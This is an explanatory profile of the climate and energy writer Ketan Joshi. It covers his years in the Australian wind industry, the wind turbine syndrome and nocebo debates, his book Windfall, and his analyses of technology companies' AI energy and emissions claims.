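# Ketan Joshi: from the Australian wind industry to Windfall and the climate impact of AI

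## Work in the Australian wind industry and government agencies, to 2019

Ketan Joshi is an Australian climate and energy analyst and writer who lives in Oslo. He started out handling raw data in a wind farm control room. People read him chiefly because he checks energy claims by companies, journalists and politicians against the figures. Since 2025 he has mostly checked technology companies' claims about the emissions of their AI systems.

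His arguments use a few units. Power, measured in megawatts (MW), is the rate at which a plant produces electricity. Energy, measured in megawatt-hours (MWh), is the amount it produces over time. A 50 MW wind farm at full output produces 50 MWh in an hour and would produce 438,000 MWh in a year. Because wind varies, a real farm of that size produces perhaps a third of this. A 50 MW coal plant can produce a good deal more, so comparing plants by megawatts alone is misleading. Greenhouse gas emissions are commonly measured in CO2-equivalent, the amount of carbon dioxide that would have the same warming effect. A tonne of methane counts as roughly 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide over a century.

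A wind farm can sell both electricity and certificates. It sells the electricity either at the going price on the wholesale market or under a power purchase agreement, a long-term contract to buy from a particular generator. The certificates are issued under Australia's Renewable Energy Target, a national scheme that obliges electricity retailers to support renewable generation. An accredited wind farm earns one certificate for each MWh it generates. Retailers hand these in to meet their obligation, and other companies buy them voluntarily to claim renewable supply. Since certificates can be sold separately from the electricity, a company can draw its power from a grid with many coal plants, buy certificates from a distant wind farm and still call its supply renewable.

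Joshi has a science degree from Sydney University, according to Policy Forum's short biography, *Ketan Joshi*. He studied neuroscience and psychology, according to the note beneath *Anti-wind turbine syndrome*, an article he wrote for RenewEconomy around 2012. *Disinformation*, his 2025 submission to a Senate inquiry, dates his start at the wind farm company Infigen Energy to February 2010. According to his website, he spent six years there, first in operations and data analysis and then in communications and advocacy, so he probably left in 2016. He then worked at the Australian Renewable Energy Agency, a government body that funds renewable projects, then as a freelance writer, and then for a year in communications at CSIRO, the national science agency, with a focus on data science. He gives no dates for these three jobs, but all came before his move to Norway in 2019.

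Policy Forum and BusinessGreen, a British news site, both credit Joshi with "about eight years" in renewable energy. They are most likely adding his time at the renewable agency to his six years at Infigen. If so, he left the agency around early 2018, which leaves a year or two for his freelance work and CSIRO combined.

### How wind turbine syndrome reached Australia

A month after Joshi started at Infigen, opponents of wind power set up a group that took up much of his time there. The group focused on wind turbine syndrome, a supposed illness that some people attribute to living near turbines. Reviews have found no good evidence of a direct physical cause.

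*The Pattern of Complaints about Australian Wind Farms* (Chapman, St. George and colleagues, 2013) traces the earliest health claims to 2003, although modern wind farms had operated since the early 1980s. In 2004, after news reports of a British colleague's claims, a country doctor in Victoria said that a 12-turbine farm at Toora was making people sick. He had surveyed 25 residents and did not publish the results. In 2009 the American paediatrician Nina Pierpont self-published *Wind Turbine Syndrome*, which gave the complaints their name. She blamed infrasound, sound below about 20 hertz that is usually too low for people to hear. Surf, weather, traffic and air conditioners also produce it.

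The Australian group was the Waubra Foundation, founded in March 2010 by Peter Mitchell, a mining, oil and gas investor who had fought a wind farm planned near his country estate (Chapman and Crichton, 2017, *Opponents of windfarms in Australia*). It was named after a Victorian town with a large wind farm, though none of its founding directors lived there. Its public spokesperson was Sarah Laurie, a former general practitioner who had let her medical registration lapse. In June 2011 the foundation wrote to wind companies, warning that they could be liable for many health problems, including diabetes, migraine and heart attacks.

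Joshi writes in *The exact wrong lesson to learn from data centre infrasound fears* (2026) that health fears about wind farms spread quickly partly for political reasons. The Renewable Energy Target was bringing big projects to many rural districts at once, and the conservative opposition at the time saw questions about health as a way to unsettle investors.

Joshi says that he began blogging because of wind turbine syndrome, and that his first published piece was about it. In his Senate submission he gives a broader reason, saying he started his site, Some Air, to correct the many errors in press coverage of wind power. Kloor, in *Anecdotal Evidence of Wind Turbine Syndrome*, quotes the blog's disclosure: "I have a vested interest in supporting wind energy".

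*The Junk Science of Wind Turbine Syndrome* (Joshi, 2012), written for the news site Climate Spectator, is typical of his writing at the time. It criticises the method behind claims that wind turbines make people ill. Pierpont had interviewed 23 people by telephone, collected anecdotes about 15 more, and explained that she never set out to prove the link because it was "already obvious". Her supporters added that only some people are susceptible, which Joshi argued let them explain away every healthy neighbour. They also asked the wind industry to prove that turbines were harmless, but Joshi argued that the burden of proof lay with whoever made the new claim.

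His best argument was that wind farms produce far less intense sound than the research Laurie had cited on the bodily effects of infrasound. Those effects appeared at around 125 decibels or more, while a wind farm typically produces about 65. Every 10 decibels multiplies the intensity of a sound by ten, so a difference of 60 decibels makes a sound a million times more intense. Joshi concluded that "rigorous public debunking is vital", and in his RenewEconomy article he said the wind industry and the media should do it.

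The complaint about susceptibility was weaker than he thought. Researchers can test a claim that only some people react by recruiting likely reactors and hiding from them when the sound is on. The Woolcock Institute, a sleep and respiratory research centre in Sydney, later did something close to this. It had 37 healthy but noise-sensitive adults sleep in a soundproof laboratory for three stays of three nights each, with simulated turbine infrasound, traffic noise or no added sound. The infrasound, set at the level of a turbine 390 metres away, had no effect on sleep, brain function, heart or mood, and nobody developed anything like the syndrome. Three nights cannot rule out the effects of many years of exposure, and the volunteers were not people who already blamed turbines for an illness. But campaigners had described acute symptoms at distances of up to 10 kilometres, and those claims are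 very hard to reconcile with the result.

### The nocebo effect and the Cherry Tree paper

People near some wind farms reported headaches and sleepless nights. Simon Chapman, a professor of public health at Sydney University, thought the cause was the nocebo effect, in which the expectation of harm brings on symptoms, the reverse of the placebo effect.

There is good experimental evidence for this. *The Link between Health Complaints and Wind Turbines* (Crichton, Chapman and colleagues, 2014) describes a double-blind trial in which volunteers watched internet material linking infrasound to illness, then went through one session of real infrasound and one of sham infrasound. They reported more symptoms and stronger ones in both sessions, and the increase was greatest for the symptoms the material had led them to expect.

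Evidence from real communities is harder to interpret. In their 2013 audit, Chapman and colleagues looked for health and noise complaints at all 51 Australian wind farms. They found 129 complainants, 94 of them near six farms that opponents had targeted, and no complaints at 33 farms. Since much of the information came from the companies, they checked it against inquiry submissions and press reports and kept whichever count was higher. They emphasise that 90% of complainants first complained after 2009, when campaigners began to talk about health. Their own table suggests that the farms' opening dates explain part of this. Twelve of the 18 farms with complaints opened in 2009 or later, and the roughly 104 complainants near those twelve could hardly have complained earlier. Likewise, of the 21,633 people who live within five kilometres of a complaint-free farm, about 17,000 live near four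 small sites with seven turbines in total. The clustering of complaints around targeted farms is more persuasive, though campaigners may also have gone where people were already unhappy.

Joshi co-wrote *Fomenting Sickness* (Chapman, Joshi and Fry, 2014), which examined Cherry Tree, a 16-turbine, 50 MW wind farm that Infigen wanted to build near Seymour in Victoria. The local council had not decided on the application in time, so Infigen took it to the state's planning tribunal. Meanwhile, on 28 August 2012, a newly formed opposition group held a public meeting in the nearby settlement of Trawool. About 100 people heard two men who owned property near the Waubra wind farm, 230 kilometres away by road, and watched a Waubra Foundation video in which residents described chest pains and nosebleeds.

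The three authors collected media coverage of the project from November 2011 to February 2013 and coded each item for worries about health, noise or infrasound. Of 126 items, 41 raised health concerns, and 95% of those appeared after the meeting. They then read the 75 objections that opponents from 53 households had sent to the tribunal. All but one mentioned health. Thirty-three named specific symptoms, most often sleep problems and headaches, and many cited the Waubra Foundation or the meeting. Sixty-four objections also mentioned the deaths of birds and other animals, and 57 mentioned the view.

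The study is decent evidence that a frightening message reached a community and that objectors repeated it. It cannot show a nocebo effect, because the wind farm did not exist yet and the study recorded fears about future illness. Its title is therefore rather too strong. The study also had no comparison community without such a meeting, and the tribunal case approaching in the same months would have increased coverage anyway. People who write objections are a select group. The objections came from 53 households, 43 of them in the three nearest settlements, which had 3,458 homes. Some objectors also copied from one another, since six submissions shared an identical paragraph. Chapman and colleagues recognised the main limitation and offered the data as a baseline. They suggested that someone return once the turbines were running to compare the objectors' symptoms with those of neighbours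 who had missed the meeting and the press coverage.

The paper also contains errors, though none of them alters its counts. The text gives the share of submissions that feared a worsening of existing illness as three quarters, but the table gives 11 of 75. A more embarrassing error concerned a speaker at Trawool, whose medical history the paper used to cast doubt on his testimony. Chapman and Joshi (2015), in *Corrigendum*, admitted that they had typed "accident" where he had written "incident". They had also inferred a head injury, which he denied, and had the year of his statement wrong.

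Two of the three authors had worked for the developer, Infigen, as the paper discloses. Joshi was an employee, and Chapman had been paid A$2,399.90, including travel, for expert advice to Infigen's lawyers in the Cherry Tree case, according to Chapman and Crichton (2017), in *How the anti-wind lobby reacts when challenged*. The media items and objections were public, so a sceptic could repeat the counting, but the interpretation deserves more caution than it would from a disinterested team.

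The tribunal approved the wind farm. It accepted that some people who live near turbines suffer real effects such as disturbed sleep, but found that scientific opinion did not support a physiological link between the turbines and these effects.

The Australian Senate's *Select Committee on Wind Turbines*, set up in November 2014, complained in its majority report that Chapman had never medically assessed a sufferer. Chapman (2015) replied that Pierpont had not done so either. That is a fair criticism of Pierpont, but it does not answer the committee's objection. The blinded experiments are a better answer because they do not depend on anyone's impressions from examining patients.

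### The defamation complaint

Joshi's own trouble began with the same committee. A wind industry lobbyist had called Laurie "deregistered" in a social media post, and Chapman had passed it on. Laurie objected that the word implied the authorities had struck her off, when her registration had only lapsed. Chapman apologised for the mistake at a hearing, and Joshi reported the apology while live-tweeting the session.

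In late 2015 he received a defamation threat on behalf of Laurie and the Waubra Foundation. By his account, it implied that he had repeated the original statement with malice. He maintains that he was plainly reporting the proceedings and that his tweet said the word was wrong. The matter ended when he published a "clarification" on his blog, after six months according to his Senate submission and nine according to his 2026 article. In the article Joshi calls it both a lawsuit and a threat. In the submission he describes threat letters and mentions no court hearing, so these accounts don't establish that anyone filed a case.

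According to Chapman and Crichton, Chapman's lawyers also wrote to a senator and a radio station in 2014 about remarks on his qualifications, and he later obtained a retraction and legal costs from an anti-wind campaigner. After leaving Infigen, Joshi was working at the renewable energy agency when Senator Chris Back sent it written questions about his attacks on "reputable persons". The questions referred to him as "Ketan Yoshi".

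### What he made of it afterwards

Joshi says the complaint made him ask why the argument had turned so nasty. He concluded that he had been working on the wrong part of the problem. He argues that health fears take hold when a developer has already angered a community and a campaign group then arrives with an explanation, and that the group depends on that anger. He set out this view in his book *Windfall* (2020) and applied it in 2026 to fears about data centre infrasound.

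Joshi credits part of this to a developer he met at an industry event, whose large project had met no opposition. The developer attributed this to generous benefit sharing, which means giving neighbours a share of a project's income or other gains. He told Joshi that the Waubra Foundation went only to places where people were already furious. In his Senate submission, Joshi adds that this anger comes out as health complaints because planning systems and the press take illness, birds and bushfires seriously, but not a resident who says only that the deal is unfair.

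Opponents of wind farms had been saying something similar. In *Wind Warriors*, his account of why he proposed the inquiry, Senator Leyonhjelm (2015) reports that rural residents had complained to him about inept planning and the indifference of industry and government, as well as about sickness. Chapman and Crichton also describe the resentment that follows when one farmer collects rent for turbines and the neighbour gets nothing.

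Joshi is more confident in his argument than the evidence warrants. The developer's story is an anecdote, the kind of evidence he used to mock. He now says that the Cherry Tree study found low-level discontent before the campaigners came and explosive anger afterwards, but the study counted mentions of health and noise and did not measure anger. It pointed to Coonooer Bridge, another Victorian wind farm of the same period, which shared income among its neighbours, and it proposed research comparing different models of development. It also noted that Leonards Hill met opposition even though it was then Australia's only community-owned wind farm. The 2013 audit lists six complainants there among about 232 nearby residents.

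Joshi also credits better developers, community advocates and the independent wind farm commissioner, an office that resulted from the Senate inquiry, with weakening the campaign groups. The commissioner received only 90 complaints in the first 14 months. But the Waubra Foundation had lost its tax-deductible status in December 2014 and was already much quieter by late 2015, about when the commissioner started work, so it is difficult to separate the effects of these changes.

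The modest version of the lesson seems right to me only if it includes both halves, as it does in Joshi's submission. He still wants regulators to pursue the people who supply false claims, and he calls fairer development necessary but insufficient.

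## Move to Norway, Windfall and climate journalism, 2019 to early 2025

Joshi moved to Norway in 2019 and finished his book there. NewSouth, the University of New South Wales's book publisher, released *Windfall: Unlocking a Fossil-Free Future* on 1 September 2020. Joshi gives the year as 2021 on his website, which must be a mistake. When the book came out, he described it to BusinessGreen as "a culmination of a decade of work, analysis, writing and tweets".

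### The argument of Windfall

The book opens with his family's move from London to Sydney in January 1994, during a severe bushfire season. Its account of what went wrong starts with wind farms. Joshi asks how they came to inspire wind turbine syndrome, which the publisher's summary calls a fabricated disease. He partly blames his own industry for failing to talk properly with suspicious communities, who felt that developers were forcing the technology on them.

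He then turns to national policy, where the main loss was the carbon price. Under a carbon price, a company pays for each tonne of greenhouse gas it emits. This raises the cost of coal power more than that of gas power, which emits less per unit of electricity, and adds nothing to the running cost of a wind farm. It also gives every polluter a reason to cut emissions wherever that costs less than paying. Australia's Labor government introduced one in July 2012, charging the largest emitters A$23 a tonne. The conservative opposition under Tony Abbott attacked it as a "carbon tax", won the 2013 election and repealed it in July 2014. Joshi's main complaint is that Australia could have cut its emissions much sooner if one policy disaster had not followed another.

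The politics got worse in 2016, when a storm blacked out all of South Australia, a state with a lot of wind power, and opponents of renewable energy blamed the wind farms. *Power shift*, Tuner's (2022) review of the book for a medical association's magazine, cites a count by the Grattan Institute, a think tank. Australian media published fewer than 50 articles a year about blackouts before the storm and more than 700 in 2017.

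In the last part of *Windfall*, Joshi argues that communities should champion new energy projects that treat them fairly, and that the public should put pressure on fossil fuel companies and their supporters. He wants public power both to speed up wind farms and to close coal plants. The first is harder to count on, because a community with real influence over a wind farm can also refuse it. He argues that people refuse far less often when they share in the gains, a point he repeated in his 2025 submission to the Senate inquiry on climate information. Sharing the gains doesn't guarantee acceptance, however, as the Cherry Tree study showed with the community-owned wind farm at Leonards Hill.

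### Reviews and endorsements

Reviewers praised *Windfall* and did little to test its argument. The bookseller Chris Saliba, who reviewed it for the trade magazine Books+Publishing before publication, said Joshi did a "superb job" of explaining arcane material and recommended the book to lay readers. He concluded that renewable energy had become cheaper, but that Australians would have saved more if the scare campaigns had not worked so well. That is plausible but needs a calculation, because a country that builds later burns more coal in the meantime but also buys cheaper turbines and panels.

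Tuner, who was in South Australia on the night of the blackout, admired the book's humility. He found that Joshi kept returning to why people were suspicious, whereas Tuner had expected a renewable energy insider to tell Australians what to think.

The endorsements are a different kind of evidence, since publishers collect them to sell books. The climate scientist Lesley Hughes, the former Greens senator Scott Ludlam and the technology billionaire Mike Cannon-Brookes endorsed *Windfall*, and all three already wanted faster climate action. One online bookseller prints Hughes's and Ludlam's endorsements under the heading "Critics Review".

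### Checking newspapers and governments

BusinessGreen called Joshi a regular contributor to The Guardian, HuffPost and the ABC, Australia's public broadcaster. He has also written for Foreign Policy, The New Republic and The Age. Much of his journalism in these years appeared on RenewEconomy, an Australian energy news site.

In February 2019, Joshi checked a front-page report in The Australian, Rupert Murdoch's national newspaper, that subsidies for rooftop solar would cost A$2 billion, or A$195 for each household that year. Joshi (2019), in *How a ridiculous falsehood about solar power self-replicated in media*, listed ten other newspapers, websites and television bulletins that picked up the story. In the passages he quoted, four of them gave only the previous year's figure of A$134. The commission that makes the rules for Australia's electricity market had put the scheme's cost at A$34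 a year on a household bill, about 2% of the total.

Joshi presumed, from something the analyst behind the figures had said a year earlier, that someone had divided the whole cost of the subsidy by the number of homes. Electricity retailers actually recover that cost from all their customers, including factories and offices, which together use more electricity than homes do. The arithmetic supports his explanation. Eight million households at A$195 each make A$1.56 billion, within the A$1.5 to 1.7 billion that the scheme was expected to cost before the press rounded it up.

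His claim that the reported figure was almost six times too high is less certain. At A$34 each, eight million households would pay A$272 million, about a sixth of the scheme's cost. But the analyst had said the year before that when the scheme's cost rose by about A$100 per household, A$40 or A$50 of that might be added to household electricity bills, which would be a much larger share. The commission's figure may also describe a cheaper year, and businesses pass some of their costs on to customers, as Joshi accepted. So A$195 was wrong as a figure for household bills, but the right one could still be well above A$34.

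By 2021 he was writing often for RenewEconomy, and his author page there lists twelve articles between 23 April and 3 May of that year. He usually criticised Scott Morrison, the conservative prime minister, and his tone was rarely mild.

*Morrison will take catastrophic climate policy failure to COP26*, published by RenewEconomy on 1 September 2021, shows how Joshi worked. He compared the government's slogan, "technology not taxes", with the last official emissions data due before COP26, the United Nations climate summit in Glasgow that November, where governments were to present stronger targets. He found that emissions had stagnated in the six years since the Paris climate agreement. Renewable electricity had cut emissions, but transport and the production of coal and gas for export had added more than it saved. He also examined the technology at the Gorgon gas project in Western Australia,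 which was meant to capture and bury four million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. It started nearly four years late and then fell far short of that amount.

The figures are good evidence against Australian policy over the period, but weaker evidence against Morrison personally, because he had been prime minister for only half of it. Joshi also warned, correctly, that the pandemic had temporarily lowered transport emissions, which made the latest figures look better than they were.

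Joshi continued his criticism after Labor won the May 2022 election. On 30 May 2023 he published a long post called "Minimum something", and on 9 June he reissued it in parts whose titles name the new government's targets, its Safeguard rules and Australia's exports. The Safeguard Mechanism sets an emissions limit for each industrial site that emits more than 100,000 tonnes of CO2-equivalent a year. Under Labor's reform, most of these limits fall by 4.9% a year from July 2023. A site that exceeds its limit can buy credits, including offsets, which represent emissions that someone else has avoided or removed.

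Joshi distrusts offsets. In 2021 he said companies used them as a rhetorical tool to justify doing little now. In 2025 he returned to the Safeguard Mechanism in an article on its "pro-fossil flaws" for The Australia Institute, a think tank.

### The case against doomism

In January 2020, as the worst of that summer's Australian bushfires passed, Joshi (2020) admitted in *This is what comes after climate grief* that he had expected the effects of climate change to come later. Others concluded from such events that it was already too late to prevent the collapse of civilisation, a belief known as doomism. Joshi gave doomism a subchapter in *Windfall* and has called it "the new denialism" and a way to protect fossil fuel profits.

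He explained his reasons in *Countering climate doomism*, a 2021 interview with Simon Copland, an editor of the magazine Green Agenda. He said hope means that there are still useful things nobody has tried, and that it doesn't depend on feeling cheerful. In his view, defenders of fossil fuels destroy this kind of hope by insisting that each untried step would bring blackouts or ruinous prices. They had once said so about grids with 5 or 10% wind and solar, but those grids worked. Joshi thought grids without coal would work too.

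Joshi did not expect cheap renewable energy to end coal power on its own. He argued that coal companies keep plants open even when closing them would save money, because the people who run them have politics and feelings. EnergyAustralia had just promised to leave coal in 2040 instead of 2042, which he described as closing "very slightly less late". He thought lenders, insurers, shareholders and courts would have to put more pressure on coal companies.

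His record as a forecaster is mixed. Britain closed its last coal power station in 2024 and its grid kept running, as he had said it would. He also pointed to a Dutch ruling that ordered Shell to cut its emissions and an Australian ruling that the environment minister owed young people a duty of care. Both were under appeal when he spoke, and appeal courts overturned the Australian ruling in 2022 and the Shell order in 2024.

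The American writer Roy Scranton holds nearly the opposite view. He thinks that probably none of the political or technological solutions on offer will work in time to save the present global civilisation. He writes that people should accept that this civilisation is "already dead" and start adapting to what comes next. In *Existential therapy for the end of civilisation*, an essay for the magazine Overland, Szumer (2021) compares Joshi's view with Scranton's and finds merit in both.

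Szumer rejects Scranton's central comparison. Unlike a person, who dies once and for certain, a civilisation can be damaged to very different degrees, and political choices still largely decide whether the world warms by 1.5 degrees or by 4. This argument supports Joshi, but Szumer also found comfort in Scranton when the measured language of climate organisations gave him none, and he denies that despair must lead to passivity. Albert Camus and Jean-Paul Sartre wrote about meaninglessness and still joined the French resistance.

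Joshi's comparison of doomism with denial depends on how doomism affects people's behaviour, and there is little evidence about that. Szumer cites an Australian survey in which the share of people who thought it was too late to deal with global warming rose from 15% in 2006 to 28% in 2019. This shows that the belief spread, but not that believers stopped voting, protesting or moving their savings. The example of two French philosophers doesn't show that believers carried on, either. Szumer also doesn't treat it as settled that the fossil fuel industry spread the idea on purpose. Joshi's definition of hope still holds, since a person in despair can agree that a coal plant should close.

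### The exchange with Sammy Roth

Two years later Joshi challenged a writer who shared his urgency about climate change, Sammy Roth, who covered energy in California. Roth's column of 21 November 2023 for the Los Angeles Times, *Solving climate change will have side effects. Get over it*, answered conservationists who had attacked him for wanting more solar and wind farms on public land in the American West. Roth said he would ideally build only in cities and on land that people had already disturbed, but that there were too few rooftops, solar panels over canals cost too much, and many farmers fought solar projects next door. Because the world had seven years to cut its emissions nearly in half, he argued, people would have to watch some pristine ecosystems disappear and let wealthy investors make extra money at their expense.

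Joshi (2023) replied the next day in *Nature and people shouldn’t be designated losers in the energy transition*. He agreed that the world badly needs large wind and solar farms, that rooftops have limits and that some opponents are plainly selfish. But he objected that Roth asked the wrong people to give way. "We need speed, yes, but we also need to maintain speed", he wrote. He argued that developers should choose less damaging sites and share their income with the neighbours, even if this reduces their profits.

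Joshi used Norway as a warning, because in 2019 it was installing wind power faster than almost any other country in Europe. Mostly foreign-owned companies pushed through several oversized projects with little consultation, the government froze new permits, and construction collapsed. Joshi declared onshore wind there dead, "possibly permanently". A court found that one project had violated the rights of Sami reindeer herders. Joshi attributes the finding to a UN court, but Norway's Supreme Court made it, based on a UN treaty.

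The example shows that a backlash can delay a project longer than consultation would have. It doesn't show how often this happens, and Norway is an unusual case. Joshi himself called it "uniquely tricky", with high levels of climate denial and guilt about its oil and gas. It also gets most of its electricity from hydropower, so Norwegians could easily think they didn't need the turbines. He said benefit sharing had worked better in Germany and Denmark, but didn't compare how fast similar projects went ahead with and without it.

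Roth's hardest case was also about animals. A share of the income may win over a farmer, but it doesn't help a desert tortoise whose habitat is covered by solar panels. Better siting helps, and Joshi cited work by the Nature Conservancy, an American conservation group, on how to plan it. Even the best planning will leave some conflicts, and Roth's question about what people are willing to lose remains open for those. Joshi is more convincing on conflicts between developers and neighbours, which he had seen while working in the wind industry.

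### Advocacy and affiliations

Joshi worked for campaign groups through much of this period. In the 2021 interview he praised a shareholder resolution asking AGL, a large Australian coal power company, to bring its plans into line with the Paris agreement. He disclosed that the resolution's organiser, the Australasian Centre for Corporate Responsibility, was one of his clients. He was also examining companies' net zero targets with the European Climate Foundation, which funds climate campaigns. His RenewEconomy byline, however, described him as "a European-based climate and energy consultant" and named no clients.

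In 2022 he joined an organisation that he does not name but describes as a global network of climate change communicators, where he worked on corporate accountability. He was therefore working in advocacy when he wrote the "Minimum something" posts and the reply to Roth, which he published on his own site.

He left the network in early 2025 and went back to freelance writing. He is a Senior Research Associate at The Australia Institute, which has published his articles on gas, carbon capture and the Safeguard Mechanism since at least May 2025. He also sits on the committee of Comms Declare, an Australian group that wants public relations and advertising firms to stop promoting fossil fuels. So he writes as an advocate as well as an analyst, which he acknowledges on his website. This matters more when he chooses which country to hold up as a warning than when he does a calculation anyone can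 redo, like the one about solar subsidies.

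## Checking technology companies' climate claims, 2025 and 2026

In late 2023 Google began claiming that AI could cut global greenhouse gas emissions by 5 to 10% by 2030, about as much as the European Union emits in a year. The claim caught Joshi's attention, and after he returned to freelance work in early 2025, technology companies became his main subject. He publishes most of his analyses on his own website. Campaign groups commission the longer ones, and his *Reports* page (2026) lists four between February and September 2026.

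Google presented the 5 to 10% figure as a research finding. Joshi explains in *The AI Climate Hoax* (2026) that he traced the references to a 2021 blog post by the consultancy BCG, which had extrapolated the figure from its "experience with clients". Companies that hire consultants for help with AI are hardly typical, and an outsider can't check how BCG got from their projects to the whole world. The number might be roughly right, but it has no published support. By July 2026, in *Google's exponential path to climate-wrecking digital bloat*, Joshi was saying that it came from "a random conversation", a harsher description than his findings supported.

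Google used the figure as late as April 2025, in policy recommendations for the European Union, but left it out of its 2026 environmental report. Joshi points out that Google stopped making the claim after he criticised it in February. His criticism may have been the reason, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

### The dataset and Microsoft's moonshot

On 23 May 2025 Joshi published *Data Collection*, a free dataset of large technology companies' energy use and emissions, which he compiles from their annual reports. Companies sort their emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 covers emissions from the fuel they burn themselves, and scope 2 covers those from the electricity they buy. Scope 3 covers other indirect emissions, such as those from making the steel in a new data centre or from running a laptop after its sale. Amazon last disclosed its electricity use for 2022, so Joshi estimates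 the later years from the growth in its emissions.

He also tries to undo the adjustments that companies make before they announce their total emissions. The largest adjustment is for electricity. A company's location-based emissions are the electricity it uses multiplied by the average emissions per unit of electricity on the grids that supply it. To calculate its market-based emissions, the company first subtracts the electricity covered by its renewable certificates and power purchase agreements. Headline totals usually use the market-based figure.

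A week later he applied this to Microsoft. In 2020 the company had promised to remove more carbon than it emits by 2030, and its executives called the goal a "moonshot". Microsoft's *2025 Environmental Sustainability Report* called it "a marathon, not a sprint" and reported total emissions 23.4% above their 2020 level. In *The life and death of Microsoft's Moonshot* (2025), Joshi recalculated the increase without the adjustments he could identify and got 55.4%. Over the same period Microsoft's energy use grew by 168% and its revenue by 71%.

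Most of the gap between 23% and 55% comes from electricity contracts. Microsoft also counts the emissions from one year's use of everything it sold earlier, instead of the lifetime use of what it sold that year. This method is unusual, but Joshi found that it made little difference in 2024.

Joshi goes too far in labelling the location-based figures "actual", because they give a company no credit even if its contract paid for a wind farm that nobody would otherwise have built. Microsoft has contracted 34,000 MW of carbon-free electricity, about eighteen times as much as in 2020. Joshi accepts that purchase agreements are better than certificates, which now account for only 22% of Microsoft's market-based reduction. But some of Microsoft's deals are with existing nuclear plants and add no new supply. The fairest figure for the increase is probably somewhere between the location-based and market-based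 figures, unless Microsoft's suppliers are understating their emissions, as Joshi suspects.

In February 2025, Microsoft conceded that AI was taking it further from its climate goals in the short term, but predicted that AI would also help it reach them. In May, it said in *Our 2025 Environmental Sustainability Report* that it remained "steadfast" about its 2030 goals. It has signed agreements to buy nearly 30 million tonnes of carbon removal. Joshi credits Microsoft with leaving these purchases out of its headline emissions, but he found that suppliers had delivered very little of the removal so far.

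### How yearly matching works

A company can buy as much renewable electricity as it uses and still rely on gas. In an invented example, a data centre runs at a constant 10 MW, so it uses 240 MWh a day. Its owner signs a power purchase agreement with a solar farm that produces 30 MW for eight hours a day, also 240 MWh, and nothing for the other sixteen. If every day is the same, the owner's purchases equal its use over the year, so it can report 100% renewable electricity and zero market-based emissions.

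While the sun shines, however, the data centre can use only 10 of the 30 MW, or 80 MWh a day. The remaining 160 MWh go to other customers. For the other sixteen hours, the data centre takes 160 MWh from the grid. If this electricity comes from gas plants that emit 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per MWh, the emissions are 64 tonnes a day.

The climate effect depends on what happens to the surplus at midday. If it replaces gas power elsewhere, it avoids about as much in emissions as the data centre causes at night. If the grid already has more solar power than it can use at that hour, other solar farms switch off and the surplus avoids no emissions. If the developer would have built the solar farm anyway, the contract makes no difference.

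Hourly matching is a stricter method that compares electricity use and supply hour by hour. Under this method, one third of this data centre's electricity would count as renewable. Microsoft has promised to use it, but Joshi found only a brief mention of it in the company's 2025 report and no details of progress.

### Single prompts and total consumption

In mid-2025 AI companies began to publish the energy use of single prompts. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in June that an average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 watt-hours. In August Google estimated that the median text prompt to its chatbot Gemini uses 0.24 watt-hours, which it compared to watching television for nine seconds. Joshi replied the same week in *Big tech's selective disclosure masks AI's real climate impact*.

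His best point is about Google's use of the median. Suppose nine prompts use 0.24 watt-hours each and the tenth, a long reasoning task, uses 24. The median is still 0.24, but the average is 2.6, and only the average can be multiplied by the number of prompts to get the total. Google said it chose the median because a few very demanding prompts would distort the average. The median makes sense for describing a typical prompt, but it is little help in estimating Google's whole footprint. Google also left out images and video, although video uses far more energy than text.

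Joshi aimed part of the post at Andy Masley, the head of a Washington effective altruism group, who had argued in two long essays that using ChatGPT is not bad for the environment. Masley answered in the comments that he disagreed "pretty strongly" that asking about individual prompts individualises the problem too much. Joshi accepts that one query is a small part of a person's daily energy use, and the two disagree less about the numbers than about which question matters. Masley's figures are useful to someone who feels guilty about asking a chatbot for a recipe, but much less so to a regulator deciding whether a data centre may have its own gas plant.

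Joshi returned to Google's total in July 2026. Google's electricity use had risen from 31 terawatt-hours (31 million MWh) in 2024 to 43 in 2025, roughly what New Zealand uses. The 12 terawatt-hour increase followed one of 7 the year before. Joshi assumed that AI accounted for only 15% of the 2025 total. At 0.24 watt-hours per prompt, Google would have had to answer about 75 billion prompts a day to use that much. OpenAI reported 2.5 billion a day in 2025 for ChatGPT, which is several times more popular than Gemini.

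The arithmetic is right, and it shows that typical text prompts can't explain that much electricity, but it doesn't identify what does. Joshi points to automatic summaries in search results, video generation and automated use by businesses. Training new models also takes electricity, as do the older AI systems that rank search results and advertisements. Google doesn't publish a breakdown that would show what accounts for the electricity, although it admits that its AI construction is "accelerating faster than the grid is decarbonizing".

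Google also said its products had helped others avoid 41 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent in 2025, more than its own footprint. (Joshi writes "41 million megatonnes", which is a million times too high.) Most of the claimed reduction came from clean energy projects whose developers had used Google Earth to choose sites, and Google counted all the emissions those projects avoided that year. The developers could have used other satellite images, so Joshi is right to call this absurd.

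Joshi calls Google "far less bad" than many other technology companies because it supports large clean energy projects and long-duration storage. Axios' *AI boom puts Big Tech's transparency to the test* (2026) describes Google and Microsoft as the leaders in clean energy investment, though the benefits of that investment may take years to appear.

Researchers have made similar criticisms in calmer language. In June 2025 the NewClimate Institute, a German research group, reviewed five technology companies and called its findings *The tech sector has a climate strategy crisis*. Thomas Le Goff, who teaches at the French engineering school Télécom Paris, examined the companies' sustainability reports in *Not greenwashing, but still…* (2025) and concluded that selective metrics and market-based accounting obscure their actual impact. The case against the accounting therefore doesn't depend on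 Joshi or on his accusation of greenwashing.

### The AI Climate Hoax

On 17 February 2026 Joshi published a study of the claim that AI will do the climate more good than harm. According to Stand.earth's *Report exposes Big Tech's AI climate hoax* (2026), it came out just before an international AI summit in India. Six organisations commissioned and published the study: Beyond Fossil Fuels, Climate Action Against Disinformation, Friends of the Earth U.S., the Green Screen Coalition, the Green Web Foundation and Stand.earth. These organisations already had a position, and in Climate Action Against Disinformation's press release a Stand.earth campaigner said that data centres without new, local, round-the-clock renewable power should not open.

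The study depends on a distinction between generative and traditional AI. Generative AI produces text, images, video or code. Traditional AI is Joshi's term for earlier, usually smaller systems that predict, classify or optimise, such as a program that forecasts wind or finds regrowing forest in satellite images. In scenarios for 2030 by the equipment maker Schneider Electric, generative AI uses between six and fourteen times as much electricity as traditional AI.

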